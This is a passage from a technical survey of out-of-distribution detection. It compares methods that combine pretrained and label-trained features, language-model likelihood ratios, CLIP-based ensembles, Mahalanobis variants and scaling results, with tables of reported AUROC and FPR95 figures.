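Another option is to merge the features instead of the scores, by joining the two vectors end to end or averaging them, and then compute one distance. The researchers report that this raised FPR95 by more than 20 points in one setting and lowered it slightly in the other. They name the semantic setting both times, so it is unclear which one got worse, but it was probably the non-semantic one. If the two vectors were uncorrelated, the distance in the joined space would be the sum of the two raw distances to the same class, and adding raw distances had hurt non-semantic detection and slightly helped semantic detection.

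### A language model compared with its fine-tuned copy

Later researchers have merged scores in many ways, not all of which combine general features with label-trained ones. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), for example, combines scores from several layers of one pretrained network.

A better-known method compares a language model with its own fine-tuned copy, but without using labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the probability that the original model assigns to a text by the probability that the fine-tuned copy assigns to it:

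$$S(x)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x)}$$

A high ratio indicates an OOD text. The fine-tuned copy has learned to predict ID texts, such as legal documents, so it assigns a higher probability to a new legal document than the original model does, and the ratio is low. The copy has no such advantage on a recipe. Fine-tuning the copy doesn't require class labels, so this method combines a general model with one tuned to the domain.

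The reasoning comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the distributions of ID and OOD inputs were both known, the best possible test would use the ratio $p_{\mathrm{out}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$. The OOD distribution is unknown, so Zhang and colleagues use the original model as a stand-in for it, assuming that OOD text is at least ordinary human language.

Dividing also removes influences that the two models share. A long text has a lower probability than a short one under almost any model, because its probability is a product over more words. In one test, the ID data were long posts from 20 Newsgroups and the OOD data were short film reviews from SST-2. The probability from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave an AUROC of 0.8%, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order, while the ratio gave 100%. Relative Mahalanobis distance similarly subtracts the distance to the training data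 as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues also tested new classes from the same source and compared the ratio with Mahalanobis distance in features trained on labels. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

| Dataset of requests | Known classes | Llama 2 7B ratio, no labels | Mahalanobis, label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 13 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 99.3 | 97.8 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

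The ratio was good enough on the datasets with few classes, but labels helped a lot on CLINC150. The researchers suggest that 150 classes give a label-trained model much more to learn from. The models also differ greatly in size, so this comparison can't isolate the value of labels.

The assumption that OOD inputs are ordinary language can also fail. Spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low probability, so dividing one probability by the other cancels useful evidence. On a collection of such messages, plain probability had an AUROC of 96.0% and the ratio had 86.6%. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on examples of spam, the ratio reached almost 100%. As with GNOME's weights, knowing the kind of OOD input made it possible to combine the two much more effectively.

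Short questions are also difficult because they contain so little text. For a Llama 2 model specialised in law, the ratio detected general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD dataset with an AUROC of only 25%. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the specialised model write an answer and computed the ratio on the answer, which raised the AUROC to 91%. For a model specialised in mathematics, the same change raised it from 21% to only 64%.

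### Averaging the predictions of three classifiers

Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, combine general and label-trained image models by averaging their class probabilities. Their system has three classifiers:

- an ordinary network trained on the task's images and labels
- a linear classifier trained on frozen CLIP image features
- CLIP itself, which compares the image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and uses no task images

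All three give probabilities for the same list of classes, so the system doesn't need to rescale them before combining them. It averages the three probabilities for each class and computes the entropy of the result, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If the entropy is high, the system marks the image as OOD.

The order of these steps matters. Suppose there are three classes, and each of three classifiers gives 90% to a different class and 5% to each of the others. The average of their individual confidences is 90%, which looks safe, but the averaged probability of each class is one third, which is as uncertain as possible. Averaging the individual confidences was consistently the worst option in the experiments, as the researchers expected, because it ignores disagreement.

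The table shows AUROCs (in percent) for new classes. The score is the highest averaged probability, the ordinary network is a ResNet-18, and the CLIP model is base-sized.

| ID data | New classes | Ordinary network | Linear classifier on CLIP | CLIP alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 83.2 | 79.9 | 74.0 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | 77.7 | 76.9 | 75.1 | 82.2 |
| Satellite images | held-out land types | 94.9 | 96.3 | 72.5 | 94.3 |
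| Textures | held-out textures | 71.5 | 80.7 | 59.6 | 77.7 |

On ImageNet, the combination was 4.5 points better than its best member. On satellite images and textures, the linear classifier alone did better than the combination, probably because CLIP's poor predictions pulled the average down. An equal average works best when its members are about equally good, which is hard to check without OOD data.

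Adding the general model reduced the harm from wrong labels. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% of the labels wrong, the ordinary network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell by 11.6 points, to 71.6%. The combined score's AUROC fell by 6.3 points, to 78.0%. CLIP alone stayed at 74.0% because it never used the labels.

But the case for mixing general and label-trained models is weaker here than in GNOME's tests. On ImageNet, the AUROC averaged over near and far OOD sets was 84.0% for three label-trained networks with different architectures and 84.1% for the mixed system. The mixed system led by 88.0% to 85.8% on textures, but the label-trained networks led by 85.0% to 84.0% with the noisy labels. The mixed system's main advantage was that it had fewer parameters to train, 12 million against 124 million. SCALE, which rescales the activations of a single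 classifier, did better than both on ImageNet, at 88.9%, although a larger CLIP model brought the mixed system to 88.5%.

The two projects also had different goals. GNOME is meant to flag known classes from a new source, whereas COOkeD treats them as normal. COOkeD uses the general model partly to help recognise known classes in an unfamiliar style.

### Comparing frozen and adapted CLIP

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) combines a frozen and an adapted copy of CLIP in a system called MM-Log. The system's results raise a doubt about simply adding two separate scores.

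CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors of length one and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. MM-Log computes two vectors for each image, $z_0$ from the frozen network and $z_a$ from a copy adapted to the task. It also has two vectors for each class, $t_0$ from a standard description and $t_a$ from one that training has adjusted. The score for the class is the sum of all four comparisons:

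$$S=z_0^\top t_0+z_0^\top t_a+z_a^\top t_0+z_a^\top t_a=(z_0+z_a)^\top(t_0+t_a)$$

Training adjusts the adapted parts so that this sum is highest for the correct class. It uses only a few labelled images per class and no OOD data. MM-Log's detection score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the class scores, so one strong match or several moderate ones can make an image look normal.

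The two middle terms each compare a frozen vector with an adapted one. If an unfamiliar image has a detail, such as a background colour, that the adapted network has learned to associate with a known class, $z_a^\top t_a$ may be high. For the total to be high, the image must also match the class when one of the two vectors comes from the frozen model, which never learned that association.

A short proof shows that disagreement limits the score. If the frozen and adapted vectors of an image differ by an angle $\alpha_z$, their sum has length $2\cos(\alpha_z/2)$, and the same holds for the class vectors with an angle $\alpha_t$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

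$$S\le 4\cos\frac{\alpha_z}{2}\cos\frac{\alpha_t}{2}$$

If adaptation has turned an image's vector by 90 degrees, the image's score can be at most 2.83 out of 4. As Tamang and colleagues acknowledge, this bound proves that the score responds to disagreement, but not that OOD images cause more disagreement than normal ones.

They therefore tested which terms were useful, using ImageNet as the ID data. The distant OOD sets include nature photographs, places and textures, while the nearer ones contain objects that look more like ImageNet's classes. The figures are average AUROCs in percent.

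| Terms in the score | Distant OOD sets | Nearer OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen image, frozen text | 90.7 | 82.2 |
| Adapted image, adapted text | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| Sum of the two above | 90.0 | 80.7 |
| Adapted image, adapted text + adapted image, frozen text | 90.9 | 82.0 |
| Adapted image, adapted text + frozen image, adapted text | 94.6 | 88.0 |
| All four | 95.7 | 89.1 |

Adding the frozen score to the adapted one was slightly worse than using the frozen score alone. This sum is the closest equivalent to GNOME's average. The two experiments differ because MM-Log adds cosines without standardising them and these OOD sets change class and source together. Still, the result shows that combining a general score with an adapted one does not guarantee a gain.

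Most of the improvement came from comparing the frozen image vector with the adapted class descriptions. This comparison was probably not enough by itself, since CoOp, an earlier method that adapts the descriptions and leaves the image network frozen, averaged 90.0% AUROC on the distant sets. The benefit seems to come from training the adapted image network and the descriptions together while also requiring the descriptions to match the frozen image vectors.

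MM-Log's classification accuracy rose steadily with more labelled images per class, but its detection did not. Detection was best with one or sixteen images per class. The frozen terms therefore did not fully protect the detector from further adaptation.

### Using the strongest alarm

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, argues that any fixed weighting of the scores will do badly on at least one kind of shift, so the detector should use the most extreme score for each input. The paper's system, EncMin2L, uses frozen CLIP, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 networks. None was trained on the task's labels, so the system combines general detectors without adding a task-specific representation.

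For each network, a diffusion model learns how likely feature vectors are among ID images. EncMin2L then converts a new image's likelihood into a p-value, the share of ID validation images that are at least as unlikely. This puts all the detectors on the same scale, even if their scores are distributed differently. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) uses the same kind of conversion before it multiplies a detector's score by a score based on logical rules.

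EncMin2L uses the smallest p-value as its score, which is Tippett's test. The main alternative, Fisher's test, adds the logarithms of all the p-values. With three independent detectors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, Tippett's test flags an input if any p-value is below about 0.017. It flags an input with p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5, which Fisher's test accepts. If the p-values are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, Fisher's test flags the input and Tippett's accepts it. This is the same choice as between the maximum and the average in the sentiment example.

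The networks did turn out to specialise. The table shows AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 (new classes) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7 | 84.1 | 90.7 |
| DINOv2 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 98.1 |
| All three, smallest p-value | 95.1 | 94.2 | 96.3 |

DINOv2 detected new classes well but could barely detect blur, noise and similar corruptions, because its pretraining made its features insensitive to them. General features usually show the reverse pattern. Combining several general networks can therefore sometimes cover both kinds of shift without fine-tuning on the task.

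Bhuyan also anticipated these differences without OOD data, by blurring ID images, adding noise to them and measuring how far their likelihood fell. It fell by 4,171 for one version of the ResNet-50 detector and by 81 for one version of the DINOv2 detector. Across six detectors, two for each of three networks, ranking by the size of the fall gave the same order as ranking by AUROC on the corrupted images. The sample is small, and blur and noise are the same sort of change that the test used. But the result suggests that ID data can help guide the choice of which networks to combine, even if it can't determine the best weights.

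According to a theorem in the paper, using the smallest p-value across detectors flags at least as many OOD inputs as the best single detector when both use the same cut-off. However, the combination then also raises more false alarms. Three independent detectors, each with a cut-off of 0.05, would together flag about 14% of normal images. At an equal false-alarm rate, the combination can do worse than the best single detector, and it did in every column of the table.

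Combining the networks reduced performance more with CIFAR-100 as ID data. CLIP alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 90.3%, compared with 80.6% for the combination. DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 were poor at this task, so they added few correct detections while giving every normal image two more chances to be flagged by mistake. Removing an unhelpful network can therefore improve the result. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, leaving out DINOv2 raised the AUROC on corrupted images from 96.1% to 97.2% but lowered it on new classes from 94.3% to 83.0%.

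*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one frozen classifier: its confidence, how easily a small change in the features would alter its answer, and whether flipping or cropping the image changes that answer. It standardises the signals and gives more weight to any that is unusually high for the current image, a compromise between averaging them and using only the highest. On ordinary OOD images, a plain average of the three did best overall. The variable weights helped mainly against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier fail. All three signals rely on the same representation, so TriScore can't recover information that the classifier's features have lost.

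## The case against relying on either representation

Combined scores such as GNOME still treat unusual features as a sign that an input came from another distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a mistake, because an input from the training distribution can have unusual features and an input from a new class can have ordinary ones. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck if the features it learned for trucks also fit the dog. The paper mainly criticizes detectors built on a classifier trained only on ID data, but it extends the criticism to large pretrained models, combined scores and models of the data's density.

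A classifier's confidence has a similar problem, because it reflects uncertainty about which known label applies. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier may assign them low confidence even though they are in-distribution. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

The opposite error occurred in text. A language model trained on MNLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another classified 96% of ID examples correctly. But MSP accepted as ID 96% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a similar dataset built from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so this is a non-semantic shift, which models trained on labels usually miss.

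### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues divide the errors of feature distances into two main kinds. One occurs when a network computes nearly the same features for ID and OOD inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), and it classified them with 95% accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The training task didn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, because recognising an animal was enough to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

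A low AUROC can result from overlapping features or from a poor choice of distance. To measure overlap separately, the researchers trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on images it had not seen. A real detector has no labelled OOD examples, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any detector could do with those features. They call the gap between that AUROC and 100% irreducible error. In four networks trained on ImageNet, the oracle still confused some ID and OOD images on the harder OOD sets.

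The oracle is a linear classifier, so a nonlinear detector could outperform it. If OOD features lay evenly on both sides of the ID features, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but distance from the ID features could separate the two groups well. The error is also irreducible only for a given set of features, and another network might compute better ones.

### Directions that hide the difference

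The other kind of error occurs when the features contain the difference, but random variation in irrelevant directions hides it. Relative Mahalanobis distance was meant to solve this problem. Suppose that ID features vary independently along 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that a new class is shifted by 4 in one of them. Mahalanobis distance then has an AUROC of about 77%. A detector that used only the informative direction would reach 99.5%, but it would be no better than guessing on a new class shifted in a different direction.

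Li and colleagues estimated this effect in the four ImageNet networks. They pooled the ID and OOD features, found the directions of greatest variance, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from irrelevant directions.

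In the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD images but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist images much worse.

Some of the 10-point gain might be possible without OOD data. Keeping only the leading directions removes the directions with little variation, which Mahalanobis distance magnifies. Many of them could be identified from ID features alone. Repeating the test with directions chosen from ID data would show how much of the gain depends on seeing the OOD images.

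Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, gives a mathematical reason why ID data cannot identify the best direction. Suppose the ID features follow a single Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and the OOD features have the same covariance but an average that differs by a vector $\Delta$. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends on $\Delta$ only through

$$\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert$$

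which is the length of the shift measured in ID standard deviations. The direction of the shift makes no difference. An oracle can use the direction because it has examples from both sides.

Balachandran's experiments suggest that the loss in performance is often modest. They covered 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. The gap between an oracle and the best ordinary detector was close to zero for house numbers against CIFAR-10, and typically 2 to 10 points for similar classes. These gaps are approximate, because the oracle and some of the detectors used different features. The largest gap was for posts about Mac hardware, held out of 20 Newsgroups. Using the same RoBERTa features, an oracle had an AUROC of 91%, while the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance had 57%.

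Training on examples of OOD inputs helps only if later OOD inputs resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

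### Improvements that need no OOD data

Li and colleagues say there is no simple fix. They found that relative Mahalanobis distance gave the ViTs little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD. But a different correction published the same year helped a great deal.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that in many networks the length of the feature vector strongly affects the Mahalanobis distance. Inputs with longer vectors look more unusual, whether or not they are out-of-distribution. To correct this, they scale every vector to length one before computing the class averages and the covariance matrix. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD sets, this lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in 41 of the models. For one SwinV2 model, FPR95 on the NINCO set of new classes fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

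Some of the error therefore comes from a Gaussian model that fits the ID features badly, and ID data is enough to correct it. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) went further by adjusting how strongly to rescale the vectors, again using only ID data, which typically worked better than a fixed rule. Even so, the average detector in Müller and Hein's study accepted about a third of the OOD images.

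### Why a good density model is not enough

Another option is to drop the classifier and estimate the density $p(x)$ of the ID data, then flag inputs where it is low. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes this as the best possible method in theory, though density is hard to estimate in practice. Li and colleagues reject the theory as well. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

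$$\frac{p(x\mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and even a perfect model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also argue that this ratio is the principled score. Dividing a language model's probability by that of its fine-tuned copy is one way to approximate it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single number $x$. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of OOD to ID density is $e^{2x-2}$. At $x=-3$ the ID density is only about 1% of its peak, so a density detector would flag the input. But the OOD density there is about 3,000 times lower than the ID density, so the input is almost certainly ID. Over all inputs, the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5% and the ratio gives 92.1%.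 A Gaussian model with its mean far below 0 would rank inputs as well as the ratio does, even though it would fit the ID data very poorly.

The same example shows why density is useful. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead, a detector designed for +2 would have an AUROC of 7.9%, while density would still have 85.5%. Density is therefore a reasonable choice when the direction of the shift is unknown, though not the best choice for any particular shift.

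A more accurate density model can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. As they did so, the model fitted the ID data less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. This is likely because the fitted covariance gives most weight to directions in which ID features barely vary, while the ImageNet-OOD classes differed in other directions. The same weighting had helped the single-domain classifiers detect images from other domains.

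Density models can also capture the wrong level of detail. Suppose half of the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog as 100 times less likely than a typical cat. This is accurate, but it does not help detect a horse. Li and colleagues conclude that density should be estimated on features that keep only the relevant differences, and that which differences are relevant depends on what the user wants to detect.

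Later results support the emphasis on features. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) uses a diffusion model to estimate density in the features of pretrained networks. The model performed about as well as leading detectors without using in-distribution labels, but did badly with features from convolutional networks. The type of network can't fully explain the poor results, because a similar approach in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) did about as well as leading methods on a ResNet-18, which is convolutional.

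### Adding scores from one network or two

Li and colleagues tested a method they call Hybrid-Add, which standardises Mahalanobis distance and MSP and adds them. It did better than either score alone for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, an established method that also combines features with logits, was similarly inconsistent.

This is weak evidence against GNOME. Both parts of Hybrid-Add come from one supervised network, so they can lack the same information. GNOME adds a second network that may have kept that information. GNOME also did far better than the combinations of fine-tuned copies that Chen and colleagues tested. In addition, the three OOD sets used to test Hybrid-Add contain only new classes, so they do not test detection of known classes from a new source, where the pretrained network helps most.

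The problem of irrelevant directions applies to GNOME because each of its distances adds up all the directions in its own network. In the example with 100 directions, one distance detected the new class with an AUROC of 77%. Averaging it with a second, independent distance lowers AUROC to about 71% if the second distance does not respond to the new class, and raises it to about 85% if the second responds equally strongly.

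### Larger models and harder tests

Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because a network trained on varied data computes more features that might reveal a new class. Among the 54 models they compared, those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually detected OOD images better. But some of the benefit of pretraining came from having seen the test classes. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, and models pretrained on ImageNet-21k had much higher AUROC on it, although their accuracy hardly changed.

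Scale did not remove either kind of error. The largest model in a separate comparison of twelve was a ViT-G/14 pretrained with DINOv2 on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, its oracle still had more than 5% error, and the best of six ordinary scores performed well below the oracle. Choosing the directions with OOD data closed much of that gap. Newer models may do better, since *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports steady gains from larger DINOv3 models on its hardest image test.

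Results were worse on a harder test from September 2026. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that are labelled as a known class but show something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. These images came from the same collection process as the ID data, so a detector can't rely on a change of source. The study tested 21 detection scores on each of eight supervised models. Even the best score accepted 68.7% of the OOD images with DINOv2 features and 64.4% with features from a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. These rates are not typical of new classes in general, because the people who checked the original labels had already mistaken every one of these images for a known class. With another model, EVA02-L, the best score accepted 65.0% of them but only 16.9% of the images in NINCO.

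Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, using a score that compares each image with the names of both known and unknown classes. With the correct names of the 522 unknown classes, the best model accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images. Its features therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but an ordinary detector lacks a list of the unknown classes to look for.

A language model can guess part of that list. The researchers asked one for 20 close relatives of each known class, such as similar species or instruments, and used those names instead. The best model then accepted 51.3% of the OOD images, compared with 71.8% when it used only the names of the known classes. Because this method needs no OOD images, it partly answers the objection that a detector cannot find the relevant differences in advance. But it still misses about half of the OOD images, mainly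 because the guessed names do not cover the classes that appear.

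## Whether one representation can do both jobs

Much of the evidence for the trade-off comes from older networks and ordinary fine-tuning. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and most of the researchers who fine-tuned it did little to protect its pretrained features. Better pretraining might produce frozen features that separate new classes well enough for a detector to work without features trained on the labels. A network might also learn the labels and still keep the features that identify a source if it is fine-tuned more gently.

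Larger frozen models have become much better at detecting new classes. Gentler fine-tuning has so far recovered only part of what ordinary fine-tuning loses.

### Larger frozen models

Brett Barkley, Preston Culbertson and David Fridovich-Keil tested the effect of better pretraining in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026). They tested 59 pairings of a frozen network with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text, and used no labels.

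One of their two detectors is a Mahalanobis distance without classes, with a single average $\mu$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the training features:

$$S(x)=-(z-\mu)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The small term $\lambda I$, with $\lambda=0.0001$, makes the matrix invertible. A new class whose features fell in the middle of the known classes would get a normal score, so the detector can work only if the network places new classes outside the region occupied by the training data as a whole.

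The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features of normal inputs. It uses this model to compute the gradient of the log density at a point, which measures how steeply the density rises there. It then divides the squared length of the gradient by a measure of how sharply the density curves, and flags inputs for which this ratio is unusual. For a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, the ratio is close to 1 for nearly all normal points and about 4 for a point twice as far from the centre. The ratio is 0 at the centre, which is also unusual because hardly any normal points lie there.

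The table shows AUROCs (in percent) for the label-free Mahalanobis distance in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ImageNet-200 consists of 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain new classes that are hard to tell from known ones.

| ID data | OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
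| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |

The average across the two ImageNet-200 tests rose from 70.7% to 88.7%. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the normal features spread over a wider region in the larger models, but the features of new classes moved outward even further.

The choice of detector also mattered less in larger models. On ImageNet-200, the two detectors' average AUROCs differed by 9.3 points in the small DINOv3 and by 0.5 points in the large one.

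For text, the researchers compared BERT with three sizes of Qwen3, a recent family of language models, and averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using the vector of a single token.

| ID data | OOD data | BERT | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | unknown intents | 79.1 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| SST | other text collections | 96.5 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

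More than half of the gain on CLINC150 came with the switch from BERT to the smallest Qwen3. The two models differ in design and training data as well as size, so the gain can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

The 2021 case for fine-tuning came from a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, on which a ViT scored 67.2% before fine-tuning and about 95% after it. ReSCOPED has since reached 94.3% on the same test with a frozen DINOv3, so better pretraining has almost eliminated the advantage of fine-tuning there.

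### What the scaling results leave open

Barkley and colleagues compared new frozen models with older fine-tuned ones. They did not fine-tune DINOv3 or Qwen3, so their results can't show how much fine-tuning with labels would improve a new model.

Older fine-tuned models still lead on some of the same tests. On CLINC's unknown intents, Ren and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 90.3% for a frozen Qwen3 more than thirty times its size. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, their fine-tuned ViT had an AUROC of about 99.9%, compared with about 97% for the large DINOv3.

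Barkley and colleagues conclude that their language detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. But the fine-tuned detectors in their language comparison did not use class labels. They used versions of BERT adapted in other ways, such as further training to predict words in the task's texts, and the best reached only 82.1% on CLINC150.

Many of the new classes were also ones that a general model should represent well. The CIFAR collections contain ordinary animals, vehicles and household objects, and DINOv3's roughly 1.7 billion training images probably included many examples of each class in the test. The study included nothing like the facial expressions and car models in Adjacent OOD.

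Progress is slower on harder tests. On the mislabelled ImageNet photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the best detection score still classed 64.4% of the OOD images as in-distribution with DINOv3, compared with 80.2% with a ResNet-50. DINOv2 also left errors on ImageNet-OOD that even an oracle could not remove.

A larger model also does not always have better features. When Chen and colleagues used frozen RoBERTa models to detect new classes, the base version accepted 70.7% of OOD texts, while the large version accepted 83.6% despite having three times as many parameters. The weakness of single-token features may partly explain this.

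There are also signs of a mild trade-off among the frozen models. As DINOv3 grew, detection of CIFAR-100 improved by 10.6 points while detection of house numbers fell by 1.4. Moving from DINOv2 to DINOv3 in base-sized models had the opposite effect, raising AUROC on house numbers from 82.9% to 99.0% but lowering it on CIFAR-100 from 95.2% to 92.3%. These results come from one detector and a few datasets, but they suggest that the details of pretraining affect which differences a frozen model represents most clearly, and that improvement on one kind of shift doesn't guarantee improvement on the other.

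None of the image pairings differs only in source; house numbers, for example, also differ from CIFAR-10 in their classes. On SST, where the OOD texts come from other collections, the largest Qwen3 was slightly worse than BERT. So the clearest gains from scale are on new classes, which were the main weakness of frozen features, and there is little evidence yet about known classes from a new source.

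### Gentler fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of protecting RoBERTa's pretrained features. One used RecAdam, an optimiser that pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Another trained the classification layer ten times as fast as the rest of the network, so that this layer would do more of the fitting.

The remaining method, linear probing before fine-tuning, first trains only the classification layer, then the whole network. A new classification layer starts with random weights, so if the whole network trains from the beginning, that layer's errors cause large and partly arbitrary changes in the features below it. Once this layer has been trained, its errors are smaller, and the features need to change less.

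They also tested the supervised contrastive loss and a margin loss, both of which Zhou, Liu and Chen had used in 2021. For every pair of examples $i$ and $n$ from different classes, the margin loss adds a penalty

$$\max\left(0,\;\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\right)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_n$ are their feature vectors and $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two examples of the same class in the current batch. The penalty disappears once the two examples are further apart than that, so training stops pushing them. Another term pulls examples of the same class together.

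The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same eight dataset pairs that had revealed the trade-off. All rows use Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 | 55.8 |
| Faster classification layer | 76.2 | 31.6 | 53.9 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.3 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
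| Supervised contrastive loss | 82.6 | 38.2 | 60.4 |
| Margin loss | 51.7 | 37.6 | 44.6 |

RecAdam and the faster classification layer slightly improved detection of both kinds of shift, so ordinary fine-tuning was not the best possible compromise. Linear probing improved detection of non-semantic shift much more, lowering FPR95 by about 21 points, but it raised FPR95 on semantic shift by about 8 points. Its average was no better than the frozen model's.

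The margin loss best balanced detection and classification, and classification accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on most datasets. But most of its benefit came from the film reviews. With SST-2 as ID data, it cut the share of IMDB reviews that the detector accepted from 91.3% to 32.6%. With Wikipedia comments as ID data and tweets as OOD data, the share of tweets accepted stayed at about 96%. The margin loss may therefore have preserved little beyond text length.

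The frozen model with averaged token vectors (41.8%) and GNOME (36.5%) had a lower average FPR95. Chen and colleagues concluded that it is difficult to preserve general features in a fine-tuned model. They suggested separating general and task-specific features within one model, but left this for later work.

### Penalising changes to CLIP's features

A more direct approach is to penalise changes in the features themselves. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to CLIP. It builds on NegLabel, a detector that compares each image with the names of the known classes and with 10,000 words that have little to do with them. An image that matches the unrelated words better is probably OOD.

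Their method adjusts the text vectors of all these words, using four labelled photographs per ImageNet class. If $c_i$ is the original vector of a word and $c_i'$ the adjusted one, both of length one, the penalty is the average of

$$1-c_i^\top c_i'$$

which is zero when the adjustment leaves the direction of the vector unchanged.

The researchers then used the tuned model once with ImageNet as the ID data, as in training, and once with CIFAR-10, which the model had not seen during tuning. The table shows FPR95 in percent as they added each part of the method.

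| Version | ImageNet as ID data | CIFAR-10 as ID data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 25.4 | 12.2 |
| Adjusted text vectors | 25.0 | 26.1 |
| Adjustment also depends on the image | 25.2 | 20.4 |
| Penalty for changing the vectors | 25.1 | 11.9 |
| Separate adjustments for class names and unrelated words | 22.8 | 11.4 |

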